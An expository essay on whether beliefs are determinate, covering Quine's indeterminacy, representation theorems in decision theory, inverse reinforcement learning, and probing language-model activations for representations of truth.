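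This doesn't guarantee that every belief report states a fact. People can put any sentence after "she believes that", including one about the essential nobility of man. Quine saw the same problem with sentences about what would happen if things were different. "If Caesar were in charge he would use the atom bomb" seems as plausible as "If Caesar were in charge he would use catapults", but they can't both be true. Quine accepted calling something fragile, because that describes a physical structure. He excluded the general "if... would" construction because people can use it to make empty statements as easily as factual ones.

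So the strict theory omits belief talk, but the physical world it describes still includes the states that make ordinary belief reports true. If Ana expects rain, for example, that world includes the relevant state of her nervous system. The disadvantage is that people who use belief talk in daily life have no practical way to tell which reports are empty.

Eliminativists go further and deny that there are any beliefs. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that everyday psychology is a poor theory that explains almost nothing about sleep or mental illness, and that neuroscience will probably replace it. His argument doesn't depend on indeterminacy. Quine saw no real difference between eliminating mental entities and identifying them with physical ones, and preferred to call it identification.

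### True on every acceptable interpretation

Another response, drawn from work on vague and imprecise words, lets people keep calling belief reports true, with some exceptions. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* discusses speakers who had a term for "heavier than" but did not distinguish mass from weight. If their term stood for nothing, they never said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another, which is hard to believe. It seems better to say that the term "sort of stood for" both having more mass and having more weight. If a rock on the moon has more mass but less weight than a rock on earth, there is no determinate fact about whether it was heavier in their sense. But if one rock has both more mass and more weight than another, it is heavier whichever relation the term stood for.

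The same approach works for belief. An attribution is true if every acceptable interpretation makes it true, false if none does, and otherwise neither true nor false. Suppose three linguists study a man whose community accepts a certain sentence whatever happens. Their manuals are equally acceptable and differ only in how they translate that sentence:

- Manual A has "All rabbits are men reincarnate."
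- Manual B has "The spirits of dead men watch over all rabbits."
- Manual C has "All rabbits are animals."

The man is now looking at a rabbit. The linguists consider four beliefs they might attribute to him:

| He believes that ... | Manual A | Manual B | Manual C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| there is a rabbit in front of him | true | true | true | true |
| dead men come back as rabbits | true | false | false | neither |
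| rabbits have some connection with the dead | true | true | false | neither |
| there are no rabbits | false | false | false | false |

If somebody found a good reason to reject manual C, it would become true that he believes rabbits have some connection with the dead, but it would still be neither true nor false that he believes dead men come back as rabbits. In general, a less specific attribution is more likely to be true on every acceptable interpretation.

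This approach also reveals an ambiguity in the sceptic's argument. On each manual, the man's sentence expresses a definite belief, though not the same one on all three. The statement "His sentence expresses a definite belief" is therefore true on all three. The sceptic is right that nothing settles which belief the sentence expresses, but wrong to infer that it doesn't express one.

Many people find this hard to accept. It means that "Either he believes that dead men come back as rabbits or he doesn't" is true, because it is true on every manual, even though neither half is true. *Vague, So Untrue* defends a simpler view, on which only completely precise sentences can be true, so almost no English sentence is. People get by because they ignore the imprecision, usually without harm. Applied to belief, this would mean that no imprecise attribution is strictly true, but people can safely assert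 those that hold on all acceptable interpretations. They would assert the same sentences on either view, so the dispute seems mostly about the word "true".

Quine would not have adopted the three-way classification. *Vagueness and Second-Level Indeterminacy* notes that he thought some sentences are true on one acceptable assignment of meanings and false on another, yet allowed no gaps between truth and falsehood. He preferred a logic with only two truth values because it is simpler.

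How many attributions are true depends on how similar the acceptable interpretations are. If they had nothing in common, no attribution would be true and the sceptic would be right. If ties are as rare as Dennett expected, nearly every ordinary attribution has a truth value. Reshuffled reference would still leave attributions of beliefs about particular objects, such as Hazel, without a truth value.

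### How definite does a belief have to be?

The sceptic's first premise also needs a closer look, because ordinary beliefs are often not very definite. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe someone who gets to the office without his keycard and says that he left it at home. They doubt that there is a deeper truth about whether he believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or in a cupboard, and suggest that some indeterminacy probably remains. They add that this doesn't make beliefs meaningless.

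Part of the case involves no indeterminacy. If the man says "I've no idea where exactly" and would search the whole flat, he believes that the keycard is at home but has no belief about which room it is in. An interpreter who says he believes the card is on the bed is therefore wrong. His belief is unspecific, but it is a fact that he has it, just as someone can believe that a number is between one and ten without believing that it is seven.

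What he counts as "at home" may be indeterminate. Perhaps he has never considered whether it includes his car outside, and his answer would depend on how somebody asked. Then "He believes the card is in the flat" and "He believes the card is in the flat or the car" may fit him equally well. On both interpretations he believes that the card isn't at the office, which is all his colleague needs to know to let him in. So a belief can definitely rule out some possibilities even if it is indeterminate whether it rules out others.

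Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, offers an account of belief that leads us to expect this. He holds that having a belief just is having a certain pattern of dispositions to behave, to have conscious experiences and to draw conclusions, other things being equal. For example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to call them hideous when asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste if she buys a pair. On his account, what goes on in the brain matters only because it supports the pattern.

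He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who acts and reacts like one, whatever her brain is like. He also imagines that we reserved the word "belief" for people with brains like ours and used "schmelief" for people with the same dispositions but different insides. We would soon want a third word for what the two groups have in common, and would use it most often, because we rarely know how our acquaintances work inside.

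A person can match part of a pattern but not the rest. For example, a father might sincerely say that his children's happiness matters more than their grades, but feel crushed by every bad mark and keep the children in to study. Schwitzgebel would treat this as an in-between case, in which it isn't quite right to say that he has the belief or that he lacks it. In a tie between interpretations, two complete interpretations fit equally well, whereas here a single belief fits the father only partly. But in both situations, someone who knew all the person's dispositions would have nothing left to discover.

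Schwitzgebel thinks that something with no conscious experiences could at best be an in-between believer. He therefore introduces the term "belief*" for artificial systems, which requires the dispositions of a believer but not the consciousness. In March 2025 he asked Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought models of that time probably had no belief* on such matters, but were consistent enough about Paris being the capital of France to have a belief* about that.

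### Can an indefinite belief cause anything?

People use beliefs to explain actions, as when they say that Ana took her umbrella because she thought it might rain. A critic may object that a belief without a definite content can't cause anything, because a belief needs a definite content to make her do one thing rather than another.

Martin and Smith find a related worry in Quine. A cat that wants to get onto a certain roof could be in any of a huge range of physiological states. Quine called this range "gerrymandered", meaning that its boundaries suit the people describing the cat and don't match any anatomical division. Martin and Smith take him to conclude that states grouped in this way play no part in causal explanation. On their reading, talking about beliefs helps people deal with the grocer but doesn't explain what caused his behaviour.

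But the states in an odd group can still be causes. When Ana reaches for her umbrella, some state of her nervous system moves her arm, even if two interpreters may describe that state differently. Quine, who took beliefs to be states of the nervous system, could identify each particular thought with a physical state without assuming that all thoughts about rain have something physical in common. The critic can reply that the state then moves her arm only because of its physical properties, not because of its content. This is a serious problem, but it would arise even if every belief had a definite content.

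Schwitzgebel gives a different answer in reply to the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko, who holds that beliefs exist but that people wrongly imagine them as stored inner causes of behaviour. Schwitzgebel doubts that ordinary explanations commit people to thinking of beliefs this way. A glass can break because it was fragile, and a curve can get steeper because its equation is exponential, though the equation doesn't cause anything.

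Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile implies that it didn't need a hammer blow to break. The explanation is therefore informative, though it may seem as empty as that of Molière's doctor, who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Similarly, "She thought it might rain" implies that Ana wasn't carrying the umbrella as a walking stick and would probably have left it at home if she had been sure of sunshine. The interpretation on which she considers rain likely supports this explanation, and so does the one on which she considers it unlikely but hates getting wet. They differ only over a more detailed explanation.

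### Does the thesis defeat itself?

Quine states his thesis in English. If the meanings of English words are indeterminate, it may seem that he can't say anything definite, including that meanings are indeterminate.

George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, examines this problem for reference. Imagine Quine has a neighbour who uses English exactly as he does. Quine says we could correctly take his neighbour's word "rabbit" to refer to cabbages, given suitable changes elsewhere in the interpretation, but insists that his own refers to rabbits. Yet the neighbour has the same evidence about Quine's words as Quine has about the neighbour's.

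George argues that Quine can consistently say both that reference is indeterminate and that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. For Quine, to say what another person's word refers to is only to propose a translation of it into one's own language, not to guess at a hidden relation between the word and some animals. Several translations can therefore be correct. But nobody translates their own words in order to use them, and any competent English speaker accepts "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" as trivial. If Quine adopted another language and studied English from there, he would find several correct translations of "rabbit", but he would then take the words of his new language at face value. According to George, Quine thinks there is no position outside every language from which he could find all his words indeterminate at once.

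Quine had also written that radical translation "begins at home", which sounds less reassuring. George relies mainly on later remarks, in which Quine calls reference within the home language unproblematic but trivial. On that view, Quine can state his thesis in ordinary English like anyone else. Those who define truth as truth on every acceptable interpretation can instead answer that "There are several correct manuals" may have more than one acceptable interpretation but is still true if it is true on all of them.

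The sceptic who says that nobody believes anything faces a sharper version of the charge, because people normally assert what they believe. Churchland replied with a parody in which someone argues that biologists can't deny the existence of a vital spirit, because without one they would be dead and unable to deny anything. This argument assumes the theory that the biologists reject, and Churchland thought the charge against him did the same. His reply seems fair, but he still needs to explain what people are doing when they assert something, if they aren't expressing beliefs.

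George clears Quine of paradox but thinks Quine can't explain what makes a gesture or utterance an act of assent. Quine needs an explanation because a correct manual must preserve stimulus meaning, which depends on what prompts a speaker to assent. He can't say that assent expresses inner agreement, because he allows only publicly observable facts. He can't identify it with activity in certain muscle fibres either, since observers don't normally see these fibres and they may differ from one speaker to another. Repeating a speaker's statements back to him helps a linguist find assent, but it doesn't explain what assent is.

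George thinks the most natural way to define assent is as whatever a correct manual translates as "Yes". But this is circular, because Quine has already used assent to define a correct manual. Late in his career Quine adopted a looser standard, that a good manual makes for smooth conversation and successful negotiation. He did not explain in behavioural terms what makes a conversation smooth. Without a clearer account of the facts a manual must fit, he can't show that two rival manuals fit them equally well, and the sceptic can't use his argument to support the claim that nothing fixes what people believe.

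## Can an agent's beliefs be recovered from its choices?

A linguist can't translate anything until she knows when speakers assent. Decision theorists start from choices instead, such as whether Ana takes her umbrella or accepts a bet. They ask whether all the choices she would make determine how strongly she believes things and how much she values the possible outcomes. Because they express beliefs and values as numbers, they can prove some of the answers.

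### Measuring belief with preferences

The philosopher Frank Ramsey described a method for recovering beliefs from choices in "Truth and Probability" (1926). Suppose Ana prefers cake to a biscuit and doesn't care how a coin lands, apart from what it wins her. Someone lets her choose between two bets, one that gives her cake on heads and a biscuit on tails, and one that does the reverse. If she has no preference between them, she presumably considers heads and tails equally likely. Ramsey could then use the coin to measure how much she values other things. If she has no preference between getting a pear for certain and tossing the coin for cake or a biscuit, the pear's value to her is halfway between theirs.

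Once outcomes have values, her preferences also yield her other degrees of belief. For example, cake might be worth 10 to her, an apple 6 and a biscuit 0. If she is indifferent between an apple for certain and a gamble that gives her cake if it rains and a biscuit if it doesn't, then 10 × P(rain) = 6, so her degree of belief in rain is 0.6.

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known general result in 1954. As *Context-dependent Utilities* (2015) summarises it, Savage starts with a set of possible states of the world and treats an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. He proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, they match the acts' expected utilities, calculated from unique probabilities and from numerical utilities for the consequences. (One axiom is that anyone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a*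 to *c*.) The expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over all states *s*, P(*s*) is the probability of a state, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of what the act leads to in that state. Decision theorists call results like Savage's representation theorems. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

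The probabilities are unique only if we assume that a prize is worth the same to the agent in every state. Suppose Ana would rather have a ticket that pays £10 if it rains than one that pays £10 if it stays dry. Savage would infer that she considers rain more likely, but she may instead value the money more in the rain because she would need a taxi.

Savage could treat "£10 on a wet day" and "£10 on a dry day" as different consequences. But his theorem requires preferences among acts that combine any consequence with any state. Ana would therefore have to consider an act that gives her "£10 on a wet day" when the day is dry, and it is hard to know how she should rank it against other acts.

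### When an outcome's value depends on the weather

Without the assumption that outcomes are worth the same in every state, the probabilities are no longer unique. Take any other probability function P′ that gives zero probability to the same states as P, and define new utilities by

*u*′(*a*, *s*) = *u*(*a*, *s*) × P(*s*) / P′(*s*).

States with zero probability add nothing to the sum, so their utilities don't matter. Multiplying both sides by P′(*s*) gives P′(*s*) × *u*′(*a*, *s*) = P(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*). Every term in the sum stays the same, so every act keeps its expected utility, and the two accounts predict the same preferences.

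The two observers' disagreement about Ana's umbrella is an example:

| | She considers rain likely | She considers rain unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Utility of the umbrella in rain | 5 | 15 |
| Utility of the umbrella when dry | 3 | 1.5 |
| Utility of no umbrella in rain | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of no umbrella when dry | 8 | 4 |
| Expected utility of the umbrella | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 | 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 4.2 |
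| Expected utility of no umbrella | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |

Tripling the utilities in rain offsets lowering its probability from 0.6 to 0.2, and halving the utilities in dry weather offsets raising its probability from 0.4 to 0.8. Both accounts therefore give each kind of weather the same weight in her decision. The chance of rain counts 3 in favour of the umbrella (0.6 × 5 = 0.2 × 15 = 3), and the chance of dry weather counts 2 against it (0.4 × (8 − 3) = 0.8 × (4 − 1.5) = 2). Her choices fix these products but not how much of each comes from belief and how much from desire, so the probability of rain could be any number strictly between 0 and 1.

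A bet on the weather would normally help the observers decide. Suppose Ana will pay up to £6 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains. This fits a probability of 0.6, but it also fits 0.2 if a pound is worth six times as much to her in the rain as in dry weather. The second observer can therefore keep his account, but he has to say that she values money in a strange way.

New evidence doesn't separate the two accounts either, as long as Ana updates by Bayes' rule. If a grey sky is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather, seeing one doubles the odds of rain on both accounts, and they still predict the same preferences.

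Even if she is told the chance of rain, her choices alone may not show which account is right. If she learns that it is exactly 50 per cent and believes this, the first account makes her indifferent about the umbrella, since both options have an expected utility of 4. On the second, the umbrella is clearly better, at 8.25 against 2. But if she is indifferent, the second observer can say that she puts the chance at only one in seven, which makes the options equal on his account too. Lewis's principle of charity would count against him, because he has to suppose that she distrusts a figure she has every reason to accept.

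Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made a similar point in 1990 using exchange rates. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar if the rate is 100 and receiving a dollar if it is 200. If a dollar is worth the same to him at either rate, he considers the two rates equally likely. But he is also indifferent between receiving 100 yen at the lower rate and 200 yen at the higher one. If a yen is worth the same to him at either rate, he considers the lower rate twice as likely, with a probability of 2/3. Each assumption yields a single probability from the same choices, but the choices don't show which assumption is right.

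Some theorists have tried to recover unique probabilities by using more preferences. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds preferences among lotteries whose prizes come with a state attached, such as a half chance of rain with an umbrella and a half chance of dry weather without one. These show how much a person values an outcome in one state compared with another. If both sets of preferences satisfy the usual axioms and agree within each state, the probabilities conditional on a certain set of states are unique. But Ana can't normally choose the weather, so an observer would have to ask her what she would prefer, or guess what she would do if she could choose, and assume that she accepts the stated chances.

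### From a representation to a state of mind

Even a unique probability function might not describe what a person believes. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that describing a cash machine as a bank clerk with a tireless work ethic doesn't make it one. Similarly, a theorem may show that someone acts as if she were maximising expected utility without showing that she is.

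They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet still prefers to keep her safe. Savage's theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe his state of mind.

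An interpretivist could reply that this story makes no sense. If Holmes would still do and say everything he would have before, then his old beliefs and desires remain the best interpretation of him. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this kind of reply and answer that it adds an assumption about how beliefs relate to preferences, and that the theorem supplies no such assumption.

They doubt that any such assumption will work. If it is an empirical claim, psychology counts against it. People give in to temptation when they know better, and many would sooner leave the room than brush a cockroach off the desk, although they know it is harmless. Beliefs also affect emotions, so preferences seem unlikely to determine beliefs completely. If the assumption isn't empirical, they think the resulting account of belief is uninteresting. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*,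 agrees that the theorems give no reason to think the constructed probabilities match a person's degrees of belief.

Lyle Zynda (2000) showed that even with the utilities fixed, one can describe an expected utility maximiser without using probabilities. We can multiply each of Ana's degrees of belief by 9 and add 1, so that they run from 1 to 10. Her belief in rain becomes 6.4 and her belief in dry weather 4.6. These numbers break the laws of probability, because they add to 11 while her belief that it will either rain or stay dry is 10. But if she decides by a rule that subtracts 1 and divides by 9 before weighting the utilities, she makes the same choices.

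Zynda's alternative looks more like a change of scale than a change of belief, since Ana considers rain more likely than not on both accounts. The umbrella table is more troubling because she considers rain more likely than not in only one of its two columns.

### Inferring what an irrational agent wants

Machine learning researchers face a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. They usually assume that the agent chooses well, apart from random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens if nobody knows how rational the agent is.

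An agent can be described by a reward function *R*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed behaviour π if *p*(*R*) = π. Any reward function can be part of a fitting pair, because there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward. So even if we knew everything an agent would do, we couldn't rule out any reward function from its behaviour alone.

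Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that this rule favours absurd accounts such as these:

- Ana values nothing, and simply behaves as she does.
- She values doing exactly what she does in each situation, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
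- She hates doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any account that fits her behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Simplicity favours the absurd accounts, because they add almost nothing to the behaviour. A realistic account has to add a good deal, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate. Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic account from its reverse, in which she has the opposite desires and plans to get the opposite of what she wants, because reversing both takes only a few extra symbols.

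These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic account is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are complex, and they support this by pointing to the variety of human biases and to disagreements about what is rational. Even if they are wrong, the reversed account is still a problem because it is about as simple as the realistic one in any ordinary language.

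A machine that tries to give people what they want, but knows only their behaviour, can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that it needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't provide. They think humans must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. The assumptions would serve much the same purpose as Lewis's constraints.

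### Recovering a model from competent behaviour

An observer who already knows the agent's goals, and that the agent achieves them, can learn much more from its behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent determines an approximate model of its surroundings.

Suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door. Researchers give it a choice of two goals for its next 100 presses: the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. The robot has to commit to one with its first action. A competent robot will usually choose the more likely result. If it chooses "more than *k*" whenever *k* is below 30 and "at most *k*" otherwise, the door probably opens on about 30 per cent of presses. The researchers can learn this from the robot's choices without pressing the button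 themselves.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, where the agent can see the current state, can eventually reach any state from any other, and has at least two actions. The probability that an action leads from one state to another must not change over time. The agent follows a fixed policy without random choices, and takes on goals made up of as many as *n* steps. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the true probability of some transition is *P*, the researchers can then recover an estimate whose error is at most

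√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when *n* = 51 and at most 0.05 when *n* = 201. If the agent is half as successful as possible, the same accuracy requires about twice as many steps. But Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent's behaviour places no limits on these probabilities if the agent pursues only immediate results.

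They tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about competence. The average error was still low, and fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses agents that can't observe everything.

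This result is compatible with Ana's choices fitting more than one set of degrees of belief. The researchers set the robot's goals, so they don't have to work out what it wants, and they assume that it does well in the real environment. The probabilities they recover are also the environment's actual ones, whether or not the robot has any beliefs about them. Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows or whether it uses a model to plan.

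They do describe a version that recovers something more like beliefs. If the agent does well by the standards of its own model, the same method recovers that model, even if the model is wrong about the world. But this version assumes that the agent has a model and mostly acts on it, so it can't be used to show that the agent has beliefs at all.

### Predicting choices in new circumstances

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) asks how well an agent's past behaviour predicts what it will do in a new environment. The paper assumes that the agent has a causal model of the world and maximises expected utility according to that model, and that observers can measure that utility. It also assumes the agent is "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where people have observed it.

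Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between treatments A and B. Blood pressure also affects recovery. Observers know how often patients recover on each treatment at each level of blood pressure, and so does the system. It now has to treat patients who are taking a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at a level that only 40 per cent of patients had before. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit all the earlier observations but disagree about these patients:

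| | Recovery on treatment A | Recovery on treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed before the second drug | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, on one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, on the other model | 80% | 40% |

A system that uses one model will choose B, and a system that uses the other will choose A. The models can differ because 60 per cent of patients had a different blood pressure, and nobody has observed how they would respond if the drug changed it.

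The observations still limit what the system can believe. B helped more among the patients who already had the fixed blood pressure, which adds 20 percentage points to its advantage across all patients. The remaining 60 per cent could all do better on B or all do better on A, so the system's estimate of B's overall advantage must lie between 20 − 60 = −40 and 20 + 60 = 80 percentage points. This range includes both positive and negative numbers, so observers can't rule out either choice. In cases like this one, they can rule out a treatment exactly when the other's known advantage is greater than the proportion of untested patients.

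The limits are looser under weaker assumptions. If the system's beliefs are only approximately correct, with an error of up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the lower limit on its estimate of B's advantage falls from −40 to about −55 percentage points. The observations exclude nothing if the system is pursuing some other goal whose relation to recovery is unknown, or if it knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not how. Observers also can't tell from behaviour alone whether the system believes its decisions are fair, if fairness means that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, because any observed behaviour is compatible with that belief.

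### What a proof about choices can establish

A belief is identifiable if a given kind of data fixes it uniquely under stated assumptions. Ana's degree of belief in rain is identifiable from her choices if outcomes are worth the same to her in every state, but not if their value may depend on the state in any way. The proof of the second claim shows that two accounts fit the same choices, but not that they are physically equivalent. For example, someone who expects rain will usually be less surprised by it than someone who doesn't, and her surprise need not affect any choice. So the proof would hold whether or not a further fact made one account of Ana right.

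The medical system is different because its two possible models predict different treatments. How it would treat patients on the second drug is one of its behavioural dispositions, which a trial would reveal. The earlier observations merely underdetermine which treatment it would choose.

Proving that a belief is identifiable doesn't establish that there is a fact about it. The trader's choices give a unique probability once we assume that the dollar keeps its value, but getting a unique answer doesn't make the assumption true. Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to assign a specific model and set of utilities to an agent that acts purely at random, even though such an agent needs no model of the world.

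An interpretivist would decide between the two accounts of Ana by appealing to the standards for a good interpretation, which count against saying that a pound is, for no reason, worth six times as much to her in the rain. A representationalist would look for a state in her brain that carries an estimate of the chance of rain.

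## Can looking inside a system settle what it believes?

Nobody can yet tell from examining Ana's brain how likely she thinks rain is, but researchers can record every number that an artificial neural network computes and change any of them to see what happens. This makes networks a good place to try the representationalist's method of looking for states that carry content. Philosophers had already used two other machines to ask whether a system's inner workings matter to what it believes.

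### A lookup table and a chess program

Ned Block described an imaginary machine in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) whose programmers write down and store every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the next remark, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle. Nobody could build it, because if every word could be followed by ten others, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

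The machine would talk as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block thought that all the intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers. A representationalist can say the same about belief. When the machine prints "Take an umbrella", it has only looked up a reply in a list, and it has no internal state that represents rain as likely and could be used in other reasoning. On this view, looking inside settles whether the speaker has beliefs, which an hour of talk leaves open.

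Someone who thinks only behaviour counts has to credit the machine with beliefs, at least for that hour. Other interpretivists have more options. Dennett stressed that no real machine could work this way, so any real thing that talked so well would have to be organised differently. Lewis's interpreter, who knows all the physical facts about a person, could add a constraint on how behaviour is produced, but she would then no longer be relying on behaviour alone.

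In a late-1970s review of Fodor's work, Dennett gave an example that challenges representationalists. A programmer said of a rival's chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, but nobody had written such a rule into the program. The habit resulted from how the program searched for moves and compared positions.

For an interpretivist, the way the program plays is enough to justify the description, limited as it is. A representationalist who requires every belief to have its own internal state must reject the description. Fodor allowed that a system can follow rules that are built into it and not stored as sentences, but he thought the contents of its thoughts had to be represented. So he could say that the program represents where the queen is and merely has a tendency to move it early. If researchers look inside a system and find no state with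 a certain content, representationalists will therefore take this as evidence that the system lacks the corresponding belief, while interpretivists may not.

### Training a probe

A language model is a neural network that calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. It turns each word (or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, then revises these numbers in a series of steps called layers, using information from earlier words. The numbers at each layer are called activations.

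A probe is a separate classifier that takes these activations as its input. To look for beliefs, researchers usually proceed as follows:

1. They collect sentences and label each one true or false.
2. They run the sentences through the model and record its activations at one layer.
3. They train the probe to predict the labels from the activations, without access to the sentences.
4. They test it on sentences that they did not use in training.

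The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It classifies a sentence as true if the total exceeds a threshold. If we think of the activations as a point in space, the weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far the point lies in that direction.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) recommend looking inside language models because the decision theorist's methods don't work well on them. Researchers can offer a model a bet, but it can't collect the winnings, and nobody knows whether it would care about money.

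A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe extracts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Probes could identify from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But the moves determine the position, so a powerful probe might recover the moves from the activations, learn the rules during its own training, and compute a board that the model doesn't represent.

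Li and colleagues dealt with this by changing the activations to correspond to a different position. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, so it was using the information the probe had found. When its training left out games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the model also did equally well on those games.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

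A representation of truth is harder to test for than a representation of a square's colour, because many other properties correlate with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like, and it can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly correct on subjects the model should know about. | States that are too unreliable to help explain the model's success |
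| Coherence | It respects "not", "and" and "or", and stays the same when someone rephrases a sentence. | States that respond to the wording |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and other subjects. | A patchwork of separate codes for different subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output. | Information that is present but idle |

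The accuracy condition resembles the principle of charity. Lewis asked only that Karl's beliefs be reasonable given his evidence, but Herrmann and Levinstein ask for truth, because it is hard to say which mistakes would be reasonable for a system trained on most of the internet. This limits the test to settled questions, since nobody can check a probe's accuracy on a disputed one, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct.

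On settled questions, the true answer is usually also the one most people believe and the one that is easy to look up, so a probe could be tracking any of these. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone and got impressive results, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

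In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried a coherence test, which looks for a feature inside a system that gives a sentence and its negation opposite values. Researchers can use the test without knowing the right answers. For example, they can be sure that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd without knowing which. But too many features pass the test. With ten sentences and their negations, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to mark exactly one of each pair as true, including one that gets every answer wrong.

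Testing combinations of sentences helps narrow down what a feature tracks. Suppose a feature marks "Paris is in France" as true, "Proust was German" as false, and the two joined by "and" as false. The reversed feature would mark the joined sentence as true and one of its halves as false, which is impossible. This rules out the reversed feature, but not one that marks sentences according to some other consistent picture of the world. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, what most Westerners believe is at least roughly consistent in this way.

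Uniformity matters partly because it helps researchers. If a model stored truths about cities and truths about numbers in unrelated ways, Herrmann and Levinstein would accept that it tracked the truth in some sense, but not that it had a single representation of truth. They add that better methods might find a uniform way to read representations that now look unrelated. A representationalist may reasonably object that how easily we can read a state doesn't affect whether it is a belief.

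To test whether a model used the activations that seemed to mark a statement as true, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark changed them and checked whether the model became less likely to call the statement true. A test like this works best when researchers know what the model is trying to do. True beliefs help an honest speaker and a liar equally, so the same change could affect their answers in opposite ways.

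### Later results on truth directions

The experiments on truth so far date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now old. Later work has explained some of the failures. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two relevant directions instead of one. One separates true statements from false ones in general, and the other also depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

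A simplified example shows how this could mislead a probe. Suppose a model represents the four kinds of statement by two numbers:

| Statement | General direction | Direction that depends on negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and affirmative | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| False and affirmative | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| True and negated | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| False and negated | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can classify them all correctly by using the sum. The sum is always zero on negated statements, so there the probe can only guess. A probe that used only the general direction would get all four kinds of statement right.

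Friedman and Duede also cite work by Bao and colleagues (2025) as evidence that researchers can overcome many of the early problems. That work examined whether truth directions carry over to logical transformations and question answering. But Friedman and Duede see no consensus on whether language models have beliefs, and the evidence about use remains unclear.

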